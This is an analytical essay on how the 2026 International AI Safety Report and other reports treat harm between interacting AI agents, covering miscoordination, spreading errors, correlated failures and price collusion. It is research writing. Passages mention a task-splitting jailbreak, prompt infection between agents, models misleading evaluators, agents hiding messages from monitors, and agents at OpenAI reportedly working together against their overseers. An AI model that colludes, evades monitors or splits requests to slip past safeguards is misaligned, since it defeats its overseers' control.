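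A table in section 3.5 gives examples of measures against biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and fake or manipulative content, along with some measures for AI risks in general. None is specifically for interacting agents. One measure against cyberattacks, dividing a network so that operators can isolate infected parts, might also stop an error from spreading. It would do little about conflict on the lake, because the agents can empty it without being connected.

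Two other passages concern the limits of testing AI systems one at a time. In section 2.1.4, on biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues note that evaluations generally test individual tools, while a real project might use several AI systems. They consider it unclear whether the evaluations therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk. In section 1.3, they discuss a set of software tasks and report that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. These tasks leave out several features of real work, including coordination between agents, so the trend may overstate progress in practice. Neither point appears in section 2.2.1, though both would be relevant there.

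The 2026 edition omits some of the evidence in the 2025 edition. Its section on cyberattacks (2.1.3) no longer describes teams of agents that search for software flaws, or models that advise one another. It discusses AI systems mainly as individual tools and as partners for human attackers.

Section 3.2 has a table of 12 AI companies' safety frameworks, none of which lists interaction between agents as a covered risk. But the section also describes a method better suited to this risk, system safety analysis, which examines how hazards can arise from interactions between the parts of a system as well as from the failure of one part.

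In section 3.3, on technical safeguards, Bengio and colleagues return briefly to ways for agents to identify themselves. They also describe how a user can get around a model's safeguards by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. In their example, a user who wants to start a car without its key asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires to connect. The example involves a single model, but someone could also split the questions between two agents, and neither would see the whole request.

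A search of the remaining sections found little else. Section 1.1 notes that agents and multi-agent systems are becoming more capable, and section 1.2 mentions researchers who use simulated groups of agents to study social behaviour. Neither passage discusses harm from interactions between agents.

The glossary defines multi-agent systems, miscoordination and collusion, but not conflict, error propagation or correlated failure. It describes collusion as secret cooperation towards shared goals, usually at the expense of others. This is narrower than Hammond and colleagues' definition, which covers any unwanted cooperation. A regulator who relied on the glossary might overlook pricing systems that learn to keep prices high, because they do so in full view of their customers and it is debatable whether that counts as "secret" cooperation.

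### Key updates since February 2026

A web search found no key update issued after the 2026 edition. As revised on 1 June 2026, the Australian government's page on the Second Key Update by Bengio and colleagues still describes that update as the second of two since January 2025. The page is only weak evidence that none came out after June, because the 2025 updates were published in October and November and a later one could have come out at the same time of year.

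## How much space the risks received

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report devotes an estimated 250 to 500 words, or about 0.5% to 1% of its main text, to the risks from interacting agents. It devotes seven pages to cyberattacks and eight to loss of control. A shortage of evidence explains only part of this difference, because research on loss of control also consists largely of laboratory experiments and theory.

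### How to repeat the count

The count covers passages about harm that comes from how AI agents affect one another. A reader can repeat it with a PDF and a word processor:

1. Take the main text, from the introduction to the last page before the conclusion. Leave out forewords, summaries, definitions, glossaries and references.
2. Search for "multi-agent", "other agents", "AI-to-AI" and "interact", and for the word stems "coordinat", "conflict", "collu", "propagat" and "cascad".
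3. Read the paragraph around each result and keep only passages that describe harm arising between agents.
4. Count the words in those passages without citation numbers. If a sentence also covers other subjects, count only the relevant clause. If a whole paragraph is about the subject, count all of it, including the examples.
5. Divide the total by the length of the main text.
6. Record separately whether the subject appears in the executive summary, a key-information box, a heading or a table.

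The last step is separate because a sentence in the executive summary adds almost nothing to a word count but may reach more readers than a page in the middle of the report.

Some cases are borderline. Cooperation that works as the user intended does not count, which excludes the January 2025 edition's discussion of teams of agents that find software flaws. The risk from many organisations depending on the same model does not count either, since their AI systems may never affect one another. Correlated failure counts only where the text is about agents that work together.

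### Why a search for terms is not enough

The number of search results is a poor measure of coverage, so each passage has to be read. Words beginning with "coordinat" appear three times in the main text of the two key updates, but none of the three passages describes harm between agents. The First Key Update mentions agents that coordinate with other agents, and programmers who lose time coordinating with an AI assistant. The Second Key Update uses the word for the difficulty of aligning companies' safety policies. Counting every paragraph with a search result would add 95 words about company policies to the second update's total, or over 2% of its text, when the correct total is zero.

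"Coordination" can also refer to coordination between states. In its preliminary July report, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns of limited coordination across jurisdictions, whose AI rules differ and sometimes contradict each other. It also uses "conflict" both for a failure between AI agents and for human-wildlife clashes that AI tools help monitor.

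Searches can also miss relevant text, such as the clause on "AI-to-AI interactions" in the January 2025 executive summary. Including the references in a search would add irrelevant matches. In the Second Key Update, for example, "multi-agent" appears only in the title of a cited paper.

### The count for each report

In the 2026 edition, for example, the paragraph on multi-agent systems in section 2.2.1 makes up about 0.23% of the main text. It has its own heading and is about 120 words long, or a third of a page, excluding the heading and citation numbers. The main text covers 132 pages (14 to 145), or about 52,800 words at an estimated average of 400 words a page, allowing for figures and tables.

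The edition also has about eight shorter passages on harm between agents. Most are in section 2.2.1, including those in the key information, opening paragraph, table of reliability problems and evidence gaps. Two are in section 3.5, on society's resilience. If each has 15 to 45 words, they add 120 to 360 words, bringing the total to 240 to 480, rounded to 250 to 500 in the table.

| Text counted | Approximate length | Words on harm between agents | Share | Prominent places |
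|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 edition, pages 25 to 109 | 34,000 words | 0 | 0% | Executive summary (10 words) |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | 4,500 words | 0 | 0% | None |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | 4,000 words | 0 | 0% | None |
| February 2026 edition | 53,000 words | 250 to 500 | 0.5% to 1% | Key information, heading, table |

The January 2025 figure covers the pages from the introduction to the end of the section on loss of control. These include the sections on cyberattacks and reliability, which can be compared with the same subjects in 2026. They exclude the chapter on risk management, which begins on page 157. That chapter is the most likely place for further passages on interacting agents, because the clause in the executive summary appears in the part on risk management. The zero therefore applies only to the pages counted, and the table can't show how much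 the total grew between the two editions. It does show that the section on reliability covered the subject in 2026 but not in 2025.

The zero counts for the key updates are based on their full main texts. The closest passage in the first update is the 31-word sentence about agents that coordinate with other agents, which makes up 0.7% of the text but describes no harm.

### How far the figures could be wrong

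Counts of the same paragraph may differ slightly, for instance if one person treats "multi-agent" as two words. This could change the 120-word count by about 10 words in either direction. The paragraph's share also depends on the estimate of 400 words a page. It would be 0.26% at 350 words a page and 0.20% at 450. The greatest uncertainty in the 2026 total comes from the length of the shorter passages, which is why the upper estimate is twice the lower one.

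Decisions about what to count can have a much larger effect. The Second Key Update has a 166-word passage on the identity of agents. It does not count here because it is about accountability for a single agent's actions, but including it would raise the share from zero to 4%. The January 2025 edition's section on market concentration and single points of failure is a similar case, and it fills five of the 189 pages of main text (2.6%).

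The figures are therefore too rough to show whether the 2026 edition's share is nearer 0.5% or 1%, but they are accurate enough to compare with whole sections. The upper estimate of 500 words is about one and a quarter pages. Doubling it to allow for borderline passages would give two and a half pages, still less than a third of the space for loss of control.

### Comparison with cyberattacks and loss of control

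| Subject | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | 189 pages | 132 pages |
| Cyberattacks | 7 pages (3.7%) | 7 pages (5.3%) |
| Loss of control | 10 pages (5.3%) | 8 pages (6.1%) |
| Reliability, all problems | 4 pages (2.1%) | 5 pages (3.8%) |
| Harm between agents | None up to page 109 | 0.6 to 1.3 pages (0.5% to 1%) |

The main text became 30% shorter between the editions, but the section on reliability grew by a page. The new passages on interacting agents may account for much of that growth, although the editions' layouts differ, so their page counts may not be directly comparable. Coverage of loss of control shrank by two pages but made up a larger share of the whole. In 2026 it received between 6 and 13 times as much space as harm between agents.

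A difference of this size may accurately reflect the available evidence. The studies needed to fill eight pages have not been done, and the International AI Safety Report itself notes that evidence from deployed systems is scarce.

The argument works well for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues' list of developments since January 2025 includes new evidence that criminals and state-linked groups used AI tools in real attacks. Writers with records of actual incidents can say more about how the harm happens and who causes it.

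This explanation works less well for loss of control. The First Key Update says that most of the evidence on AI models that mislead evaluators comes from theoretical models and laboratory experiments, and that it is very uncertain how likely such behaviour is in real use. Yet the update has about 300 words on monitoring and control, almost as many as the roughly 320 on cyberattacks. So laboratory evidence was enough to include a subject, even in a short report that covered only risks with significant new evidence.

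Some laboratory evidence on interacting agents was also available by then, because Hammond and colleagues had published their driving experiment eight months earlier. One experiment with old models would not have justified a long section. But it was the same type of evidence as the research on misleading evaluators, so the difference in coverage must have other causes.

Severity may be one reason for the difference in space. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people has the same expected death toll as a 50% chance of an accident that kills 20. A report for governments may reasonably give more space to the disaster, because it would be harder to recover from. Loss of control might be irreversible, whereas the 2026 edition's examples of harm from interactions between agents are a mismanaged shared resource and a flawed literature review.

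The two subjects overlap, however, because several agents that helped one another escape oversight would fall under both. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), an Australian government report, lists failures of this kind, including agents that hide messages from the people monitoring them and populations of agents that copy themselves or take over shared infrastructure. If severity justifies eight pages on loss of control, it also justifies using some of those pages for cases with several agents.

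Another reason for the difference in length is the amount of research. In the First Key Update, the passage on monitoring and control cites 12 sources. The sentence on coordination between agents cites five, all on methods that might help agents work together and none measuring how they fail. Writers need more space to summarise more studies, especially if the studies disagree. This is probably the best defence of the difference, but researchers and funders may choose their subjects partly by what major reports present as important. A subject with little research could then continue to receive little research and little space. Reports can help prevent this by listing such subjects as evidence gaps, as the 2026 edition does with collusion and correlated failure.

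Governments also asked for some subjects by name. Bengio and colleagues explain the 2026 edition's focus by citing the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which mentions misuse, control and cybersecurity among the risks of frontier AI. Interacting agents are not on that list. Together with severity and the amount of research, the declaration is a good reason to give loss of control more space, but a weaker reason to leave harm between agents out of the executive summary, where one sentence would have been enough.

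### Three other reports from 2026

Three other reports from the same year, written with different aims, offer a comparison for how much space the subject received. They appeared in July or August, at least seven months after the 2026 edition's cut-off for evidence, so they could draw on more material.

The document closest to the International AI Safety Report is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which came out of a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann present it as a complement to the report series, focused on what researchers should study next. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes.

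Its section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents is about 440 words long, or 3% of the main report. It covers ways to identify agents, standards for communication between them, and institutions that would encourage agents with different interests to cooperate. The suggestions include systems for reputation, mediation and contracts. In the lake example, an enforceable contract could stop either boat from taking 6 fish in the first season, which neither owner can do alone.

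A companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles, one of which is "Multi-Agent Stability". This principle takes up about 780 words, or 8% of the companion report. Casper and Mindermann define it as resilience against failures that come from interactions and that measures for single agents cannot fully address. They advise developers to work out in advance how errors could spread through a system, and they advise organisations that deploy agents to test them together, even if each has passed a test alone.

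The two passages total about 1,220 words, two to five times as many as the 2026 edition has on harm between agents, although the document they appear in is about half as long. The subject also appears in the executive summary and in a box of key information. Casper and Mindermann describe the principle as one of the newest in managing agents and say that practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched, so the additional space does not mean that the evidence had become strong.

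The companion report shows that experts can write usefully about these risks, and give them a separate heading in a list of ten, while the evidence is still weak. But it gives them a larger share of its space partly because it is only about agents, and because a research agenda gives more space to unanswered questions than a review of evidence does. Some of its sources also appeared after the 2026 edition's evidence cutoff, such as the US standards agency's January 2026 request for information on the security of agents. The comparison therefore does not show that the 2026 edition should have had 1,220 words on the subject.

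The Australian report, by Reid and colleagues, is entirely about failures between two or more agents, so its share of 100% doesn't show how much space a general report should give them. Its division of space among three settings is more informative. The sections on interaction failures and their controls fill 8 pages for agents that one organisation controls, 12 for agents from several organisations that have agreed on rules, and 8 for agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority.

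The most detailed example in the 2026 edition, a lead agent that sends out subagents to review research, belongs to the first of these settings, where a single organisation can change any agent that causes trouble. The edition has no comparable example of agents from different organisations, the setting Reid and colleagues give the most space. A longer treatment could have included one, such as a hospital's agent and a pharmacy's agent that work under different rules.

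Reid and colleagues wrote for organisations that deploy agents as well as for policymakers and researchers, and much of their report analyses what could go wrong. They chose their examples partly by the strength of current evidence and point out gaps in research on the failures they describe. They say the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers AI agents at substantially greater length than its predecessor. They also cite it for the point that interactions between agents bring further risks, which they evidently found without help from the executive summary.

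The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the best comparison for the summary itself, though its scope is wider than that of the 2026 edition. According to its web page, the findings cover seven areas, including the economy, human rights, education and culture. The panel also plans shorter briefs on urgent subjects, and its next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

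The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions risks from interacting agents twice before its section on agents (2.6). In discussing why agents are hard to test, the panel lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion in 15 words. It calls these "systemic risks", whereas the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report puts them under malfunctions. In the executive summary, the panel writes in 10 words that new risks may arise when several agents interact. The clause in the January 2025 summary is the same length and just as general.

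Length alone does not seem to explain why the 2026 edition has no such statement. Its executive summary has three pages, down from ten in the January 2025 edition. But the UN panel's summary also has three pages, and it includes a sentence on interacting agents while covering the benefits of AI and its effects on human rights and inequality as well as the risks.

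## The evidence cited for miscoordination, conflict and spreading errors

Section 2.2.1 of the 2026 International AI Safety Report cites 16 works for its statements about interacting agents. Half report experiments, mostly with small groups of language-model agents in simulations or standard tests. These experiments show that agents can ruin a shared resource, fail to work together and pass on one another's mistakes. None of them measures how often these failures happen in deployed systems.

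### The 16 works

The works are numbers 614, 616, 627, 645 to 656 and 687 in the edition's reference list. In the table, a method counts as an experiment if its developers tested it.

| Type of work | Reference numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and tested methods | 616, 627, 649, 651, 652, 653, 654, 655 | 8 |
| Reviews, textbooks, taxonomies and guidance | 614, 645, 646, 647, 648, 656 | 6 |
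| Theory | 687 | 1 |
| Company documents | 650 | 1 |

Some works fit in more than one row. Hammond and colleagues' paper (614) is mainly a taxonomy, but it includes the driving experiment. Counting it as an experiment would raise the total for experiments to nine.

Bengio and colleagues cite five of the works (645 to 649) to explain that agents may have shared or individual goals. Three of the five date from 2009 or earlier, including textbooks by Ferber and Wooldridge. They suit a definition, but they can't show how agents based on language models fail. The company document is Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System*, the source for the example of a lead agent with subagents. It describes a real system, but the edition cites it for the system's design, not for any failure.

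### Agents that share a resource

In their table of reliability problems, Bengio and colleagues attribute the mismanagement of a shared resource to the agents' individual incentives. They cite a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), in which five language-model agents are in charge of a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish.

Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public, and the agents can discuss them. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, fishing ends for good. The five agents can therefore catch 10 tons each a month, or 50 in total, without shrinking the stock. An agent that catches 10 tons a month for 12 months ends with 120. If all five take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each agent ends with 20. Two other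 versions use the same arithmetic, one with a pasture instead of a lake and the other with a river that factories pollute.

Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times per model. They explained the rules to the agents and avoided encouraging either greed or cooperation.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months, out of 15 | Average survival in months | Amount taken, as a share of the sustainable maximum |
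|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 55% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 49% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 52% |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Eight other models | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 17% to 20% |

These collapses are conflicts in Hammond and colleagues' sense, since every agent could have caught more. Whether incentives caused them is less clear, because even an agent that cares only about its own catch loses by emptying the lake in the first month, unless it expects the others to empty it anyway.

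Piatti and colleagues suspect that most of the models could not work out the long-term effects of their catches. When they asked each model on its own how much to take, it chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Scores on this test explained 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. In another experiment, they added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink, and groups survived four months longer on average. The sentence was meant to prompt a moral question, "What if everybody does that?", but it also supplied a number the models had trouble calculating, without changing what any agent stood to gain.

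A different test fits the edition's explanation better. Four copies of GPT-4o had three months to start cooperating before a fifth agent joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The number of runs that lasted the full year fell from 8 to 5 out of 15. That drop could be chance, but the average amount each agent collected also fell by nearly half, and the shares became much less equal. Incentives therefore probably matter, but the edition's example would be more accurate if it also mentioned poor reasoning.

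The 92% figure also complicates the argument that tests of single agents miss such failures. In this simulation, testing a model alone predicted well how a group of its copies would do. Such tests would probably be less predictive for groups of different models, or for capable agents that understand the lake perfectly but still gain by overfishing, like the two boats with separate owners.

Among the four models with the best survival rates, overuse of the resource was 22% higher when the agents could not talk to one another. In most conversations, the agents agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level.

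These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and several generations have followed. Stronger models did much better in the study. GPT-3.5 never lasted a year, while GPT-4o did in about half its runs. If poor reasoning was the main cause of the collapses, current models should do better still. If incentives were the main cause, better reasoning might not help, and could make an agent better at exploiting the others. Repeating the experiment with current models would help separate the two explanations.

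Other such experiments were available before the edition's evidence cut-off. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) summarises several, including a repeated auction for water by Mao and colleagues. When water was scarcer, the agents bid more aggressively and fewer survived. That result fits an explanation based on incentives better than the lake experiment does, because an agent in an auction can only get more water by outbidding another.

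### Teams that fail at a common task

The opening paragraph of section 2.2.1 cites two works for the claim that multi-agent systems can fail through miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Hammond and colleagues describe all three. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) supports only miscoordination, because it covers teams of agents that work together on a single task.

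In one of their examples, a supervisor agent needs to log in to an account. A second agent, which handles the phone, has the required username format but doesn't pass it on, and the supervisor doesn't request it. The supervisor keeps trying to log in with the wrong username until the task fails, even though both agents have the same goal and the information they need is already in the system.

Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 traces, which are full records of a system's attempt at a task, from seven open-source systems. The tasks included programming, mathematics and general questions. Six experts read about 150 of the traces and listed 14 types of failure. Three annotators then labelled samples and revised the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used OpenAI's o1 model to label the full collection,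 after its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time in a test.

The seven systems failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. About 44% of the failures came from the systems' design, for example when agents repeated steps or did not recognise that they had finished. Another 32% were classed as "inter-agent misalignment", and 24% involved missing or inadequate checks of the result.

The 32% is probably too high as an estimate of miscoordination. It includes cases in which an agent's action did not match its own reasoning. These make up 13% of all failures and can happen to an agent working alone. Without them, the share is 19%, which still includes cases in which an agent drifted from the task, and those may not always involve another agent either. All the traces come from multi-agent systems, so the figures also can't show how many of the failures a single agent would have avoided.

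Experiments that change a system but keep the same model give better evidence that organisation matters. ChatDev is a program in which agents play the roles of staff at a software company. In some runs, the agent playing the product chief ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check of the finished program against the original goal raised it by 15.6%, because earlier checks had often tested only whether the code would run and could pass a chess program that broke the rules of chess.

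Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone will not remove all these failures, since even organisations of capable people can fail if they are badly structured. This is plausible but remains a prediction. Most of their traces come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and older models, so the failure rates don't show how often systems built on current models fail.

### How one error becomes several

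Suppose a task passes through ten agents in turn, and each does its step correctly 99% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten steps are correct about 90% of the time (0.99^10).

This calculation shows how errors accumulate but not how they propagate, because it assumes that no agent's mistake affects the next agent. If every agent after a mistake built on it and got its own step wrong too, the chance of a run without errors would still be 90%, but a run with errors would have between five and six wrong steps on average instead of about one. A test that only records whether each run was free of errors would give the same result in both cases. To detect propagation, researchers need to follow what happens after a particular mistake.

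When an error passes from one agent to another, its cost can grow as well as the number of wrong steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A second agent orders materials for the larger number and pays extra for fast delivery. A third rearranges the factory's schedule and books overtime, and a fourth reserves lorries and warehouses. Each of the last three does its job correctly, given the number it received. This is another way errors could "amplify", although the example is only an illustration.

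The edition cites six works for its statement that errors can propagate between agents. The most direct evidence comes from Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave six copies of GPT-3.5 different roles and had them answer questions from a standard test of general knowledge and reasoning. They picked 500 questions that the group normally answered correctly, told one agent to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether the group's final answer became wrong too. They repeated this with different communication patterns, from a group in which all the agents were in contact to a chain in which each agent heard only from the one before.

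A wrong answer had the most influence when all the agents were connected to each other. When they were linked in a chain, the researchers' index of influence was up to 19% lower. The real difference may be larger, because the index divides each agent's influence by the square root of its number of links. An agent with five links has a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.71 for one with two links, so errors in the fully connected group look less damaging than they would in a simple count of spoiled answers.

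Cutting links between agents also limits the spread of corrections. Shen and colleagues took another 500 questions, which the group normally got wrong, and gave one agent the correct answer. This helped the group most when all the agents were in contact. Overall, groups with a moderate number of links answered the most questions correctly.

The experiment supports the edition's claim that errors can propagate. It can't show how often they propagate in practice, because the researchers introduced the errors themselves. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by 2025. Newer models may be better at rejecting another agent's wrong answer, but they may also state their own wrong answers more persuasively. The experiment doesn't test either possibility.

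The support from the other works is less direct. In *GUARDIAN*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025) present a method for finding and removing agents that spread false information, whether a model made it up or an attacker planted it. In their mathematical description of how errors spread, the number of affected agents never falls from one round to the next. This is better read as a description of the cases the method is meant to catch. As a general rule, it would mean that a group can never correct itself, which is hard to reconcile with the corrections that Shen and colleagues saw spread.

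*COCO* (2025) describes a monitor that checks an agent's work while the rest of the system keeps running. In its case study, a system recommends products based on customer reviews. The monitor detects that one agent has left something out and sends the work back to it. The case study shows a way to stop an error from spreading, but it is weak evidence of how errors spread without a monitor.

Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (655) describes a real danger, malicious instructions that pass from agent to agent. But this is a deliberate attack, and the section is about unintended failures. The citation would fit better in the section's separate box on attacks.

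### Agents with the same blind spots

As in the literature review, a second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first misses. If each misses 5% of errors, 0.25% get past both when their misses are independent, but 5% do when both miss the same errors.

Most pairs of checkers will fall in between. If each checker misses a share *p* of errors and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss a share *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). When *p* is 5%, a correlation of only 0.1 nearly triples the share of errors that both miss, from 0.25% for independent checkers to about 0.7%. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 2.6%.

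The edition cites only Reid and colleagues for its statement that agents with the same base model or tools may fail together. Their 2025 report, which is guidance for organisations that run several agents, describes five hypothetical fraud detectors, all based on one model, that miss the same new type of fraud. Because all five agree, the system reports high confidence that the payments are legitimate. The report explains the mechanism well and refers to other researchers' experiments, but has none of its own. This is enough to support the statement that agents "may" fail together, but not to show how likely that is.

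Stronger evidence was available six months before the edition's cut-off. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

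These percentages can't go straight into the formula for the two checkers, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong and don't measure how often that happens. But they matter for systems that treat agreement as a sign of reliability. When both models are wrong, a different answer from the second one would at least warn the user. On four-option questions that both models got wrong, the user would get this warning 40% of the time, compared with 67% if the wrong answers were random.

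Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues infer that newer models may be growing more alike. If so, an organisation that replaces its agents with more accurate ones would see fewer errors, but the remaining errors would be harder to catch by comparing the agents' answers.

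They also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is expected, since careful human recruiters would also often agree about a weak application. The CVs and job descriptions were real, but there were only 60 CVs. Because the models never exchanged messages, the experiment shows how similar judgements add up across organisations, but not how they affect agents that work together.

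### Evidence from deployed systems

Bengio and colleagues write that empirical evidence of failures between agents in deployed systems "remains limited". This was a fair description in December 2025. The evidence they cite for conflict comes from a simulation, and that for miscoordination and spreading errors comes mainly from standard tests. "Limited" may even overstate the evidence, because none of the 16 works gives a failure rate for agents in everyday use.

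In its list of evidence gaps, the International AI Safety Report also calls the evidence on collusion and correlated failures limited, this time without restricting the statement to deployed systems. This understates the research on correlated failures. By June 2025, Kim and colleagues had shown across hundreds of models that shared errors are common, though it remained unclear how much these errors matter once agents start to rely on one another.

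Deployed systems may have such failures without anyone recording them, because it is hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts looked for the earliest mistake in each record that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. They took 84 hours to review 184 failures, or about 27 minutes each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

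The researchers then asked language models to do the same job. The best result was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step. On a carefully built five-agent system, which resembles a real product more closely than the automatically generated ones, the best result for the step was under 9%. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two of the strongest reasoning models at the time, were not accurate enough to be useful either.

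The edition cites this study for the spread of errors and for research on monitoring. Bengio and colleagues also warn that it may be hard to identify when and how a failure occurred among several agents, and for that they cite a 2019 theory paper on blame by Friedenberg and Halpern (687). Such a theory can help a court divide responsibility once the facts are known. Zhang and colleagues measured how hard it is to establish the facts, so their study would also have been a good source for the warning.

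### Studies from 2026

Research since the edition's cut-off has filled some of these gaps. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents with language-model agents in real deployments, which is the type of evidence the edition lacked. The incidents include agents getting stuck in loops, retrying a failed action without limit and using up their budgets. A single agent can do all of these things by itself, so the total doesn't show how many incidents arose between agents.

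Errors can also spread without an experimenter telling an agent to be wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines groups of agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, the agents criticised one another's views, and the pressure to agree led the group to drop a correct minority view. Having more agents look at the question made the answer worse, whereas adding independent checkers would be expected to improve it. These are individual cases, so they show how such failures can happen but not how often.

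Most of the experiments that the edition cites involve agents that one developer set up to work together. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that serve different people and keep their own private information. Some of these failures have no equivalent in the list by Cemri and colleagues, such as when one agent has a useful ability that the others never discover. Repeating steps, losing the history of a conversation and restarting it unexpectedly are on that list but do not arise when each agent keeps its own records. Together, these three account for 21% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues found. Results from a single company's team of agents may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a hospital's agent deals with a pharmacy's.

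Evidence from everyday use was still lacking in the autumn. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) classifies what goes wrong when agents discuss a problem over several rounds. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show whether the same lapses are as common in discussions that reach the right one. According to the paper, the classification also still needs testing with deployed agents.

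## Evidence on collusion between agents

The 2026 edition names collusion as a concern and describes the empirical evidence as limited, but neither of the works it cites for this is an experiment on collusion. At least three studies published by the end of 2024 show that language-model agents can collude, though not that agents in everyday use do. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of agents being tested at OpenAI worked together against their overseers.

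### What the edition cites

Section 2.2.1 of the 2026 edition mentions collusion twice. The opening paragraph cites Hammond and colleagues' classification and Cemri and colleagues' study of failed tasks, while the list of evidence gaps cites only Hammond and colleagues. Cemri and colleagues examined teams whose agents were supposed to cooperate but did so badly, which is close to the opposite of collusion. Hammond and colleagues explain why agents might collude, but their driving experiment tests miscoordination.

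These citations show that researchers have raised the concern, but they don't lead to a test of whether agents collude, so they don't help a reader judge how limited the evidence is.

Economists had been running such tests for years, since many companies let algorithms set their prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer trace much of this work to a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues. It used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions are rewarded. The programs learned to charge high prices without being told to. But according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), such programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. It was therefore doubtful that companies would use them. Language models are already trained, so Fish and colleagues asked whether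 they would collude too.

### Pricing agents that cannot talk

In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing companies in runs of 300 periods. In each period, each agent chose a price, then saw both prices and its own company's sales and profit. It could also leave notes for itself for the next period. The agents could communicate only through their prices. The researchers did not tell the agents how demand worked or that the competitor was a computer program.

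The demand formula shows what the agents stood to gain. Each unit costs 1 to make. In the simplest version, A sells 100 × *x* / (*x* + *y* + 1) units, where *x* is e^(4 × (2 − A's price)) and *y* is the same expression with B's price. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither company. The table gives the results for three pairs of prices.

| Prices | A's sales | A's profit | B's profit |
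|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 36 | 34 | 34 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 62 | 41 | 20 |

The competitive price is 1.47, because at that price neither company can gain by changing only its own price. A single owner of both companies would charge 1.92. If B charges 1.92, A earns the most by charging 1.66, which raises its profit by about 7 for that period. But if B retaliates and both prices fall to 1.47, A earns about 11 less in every period than when both charged 1.92. A loses more in one period of retaliation than it gained by undercutting B, so an agent that expects retaliation has a reason to keep its price high even without an agreement.

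Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts and averaged the results over the last 50 periods. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority, and neither contained an instruction to collude. The first repeated the priority and included a warning against actions that would undermine profitability. The second included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts. They were much higher with the first, and profits with that prompt came close to those of a single owner.

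The researchers also looked for the reason. They split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences. Of these, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent set substantially higher prices than it did without the change. This is stronger evidence than the sentences alone, since an agent's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does. But the agents rarely mentioned price wars, so other reasons probably contributed.

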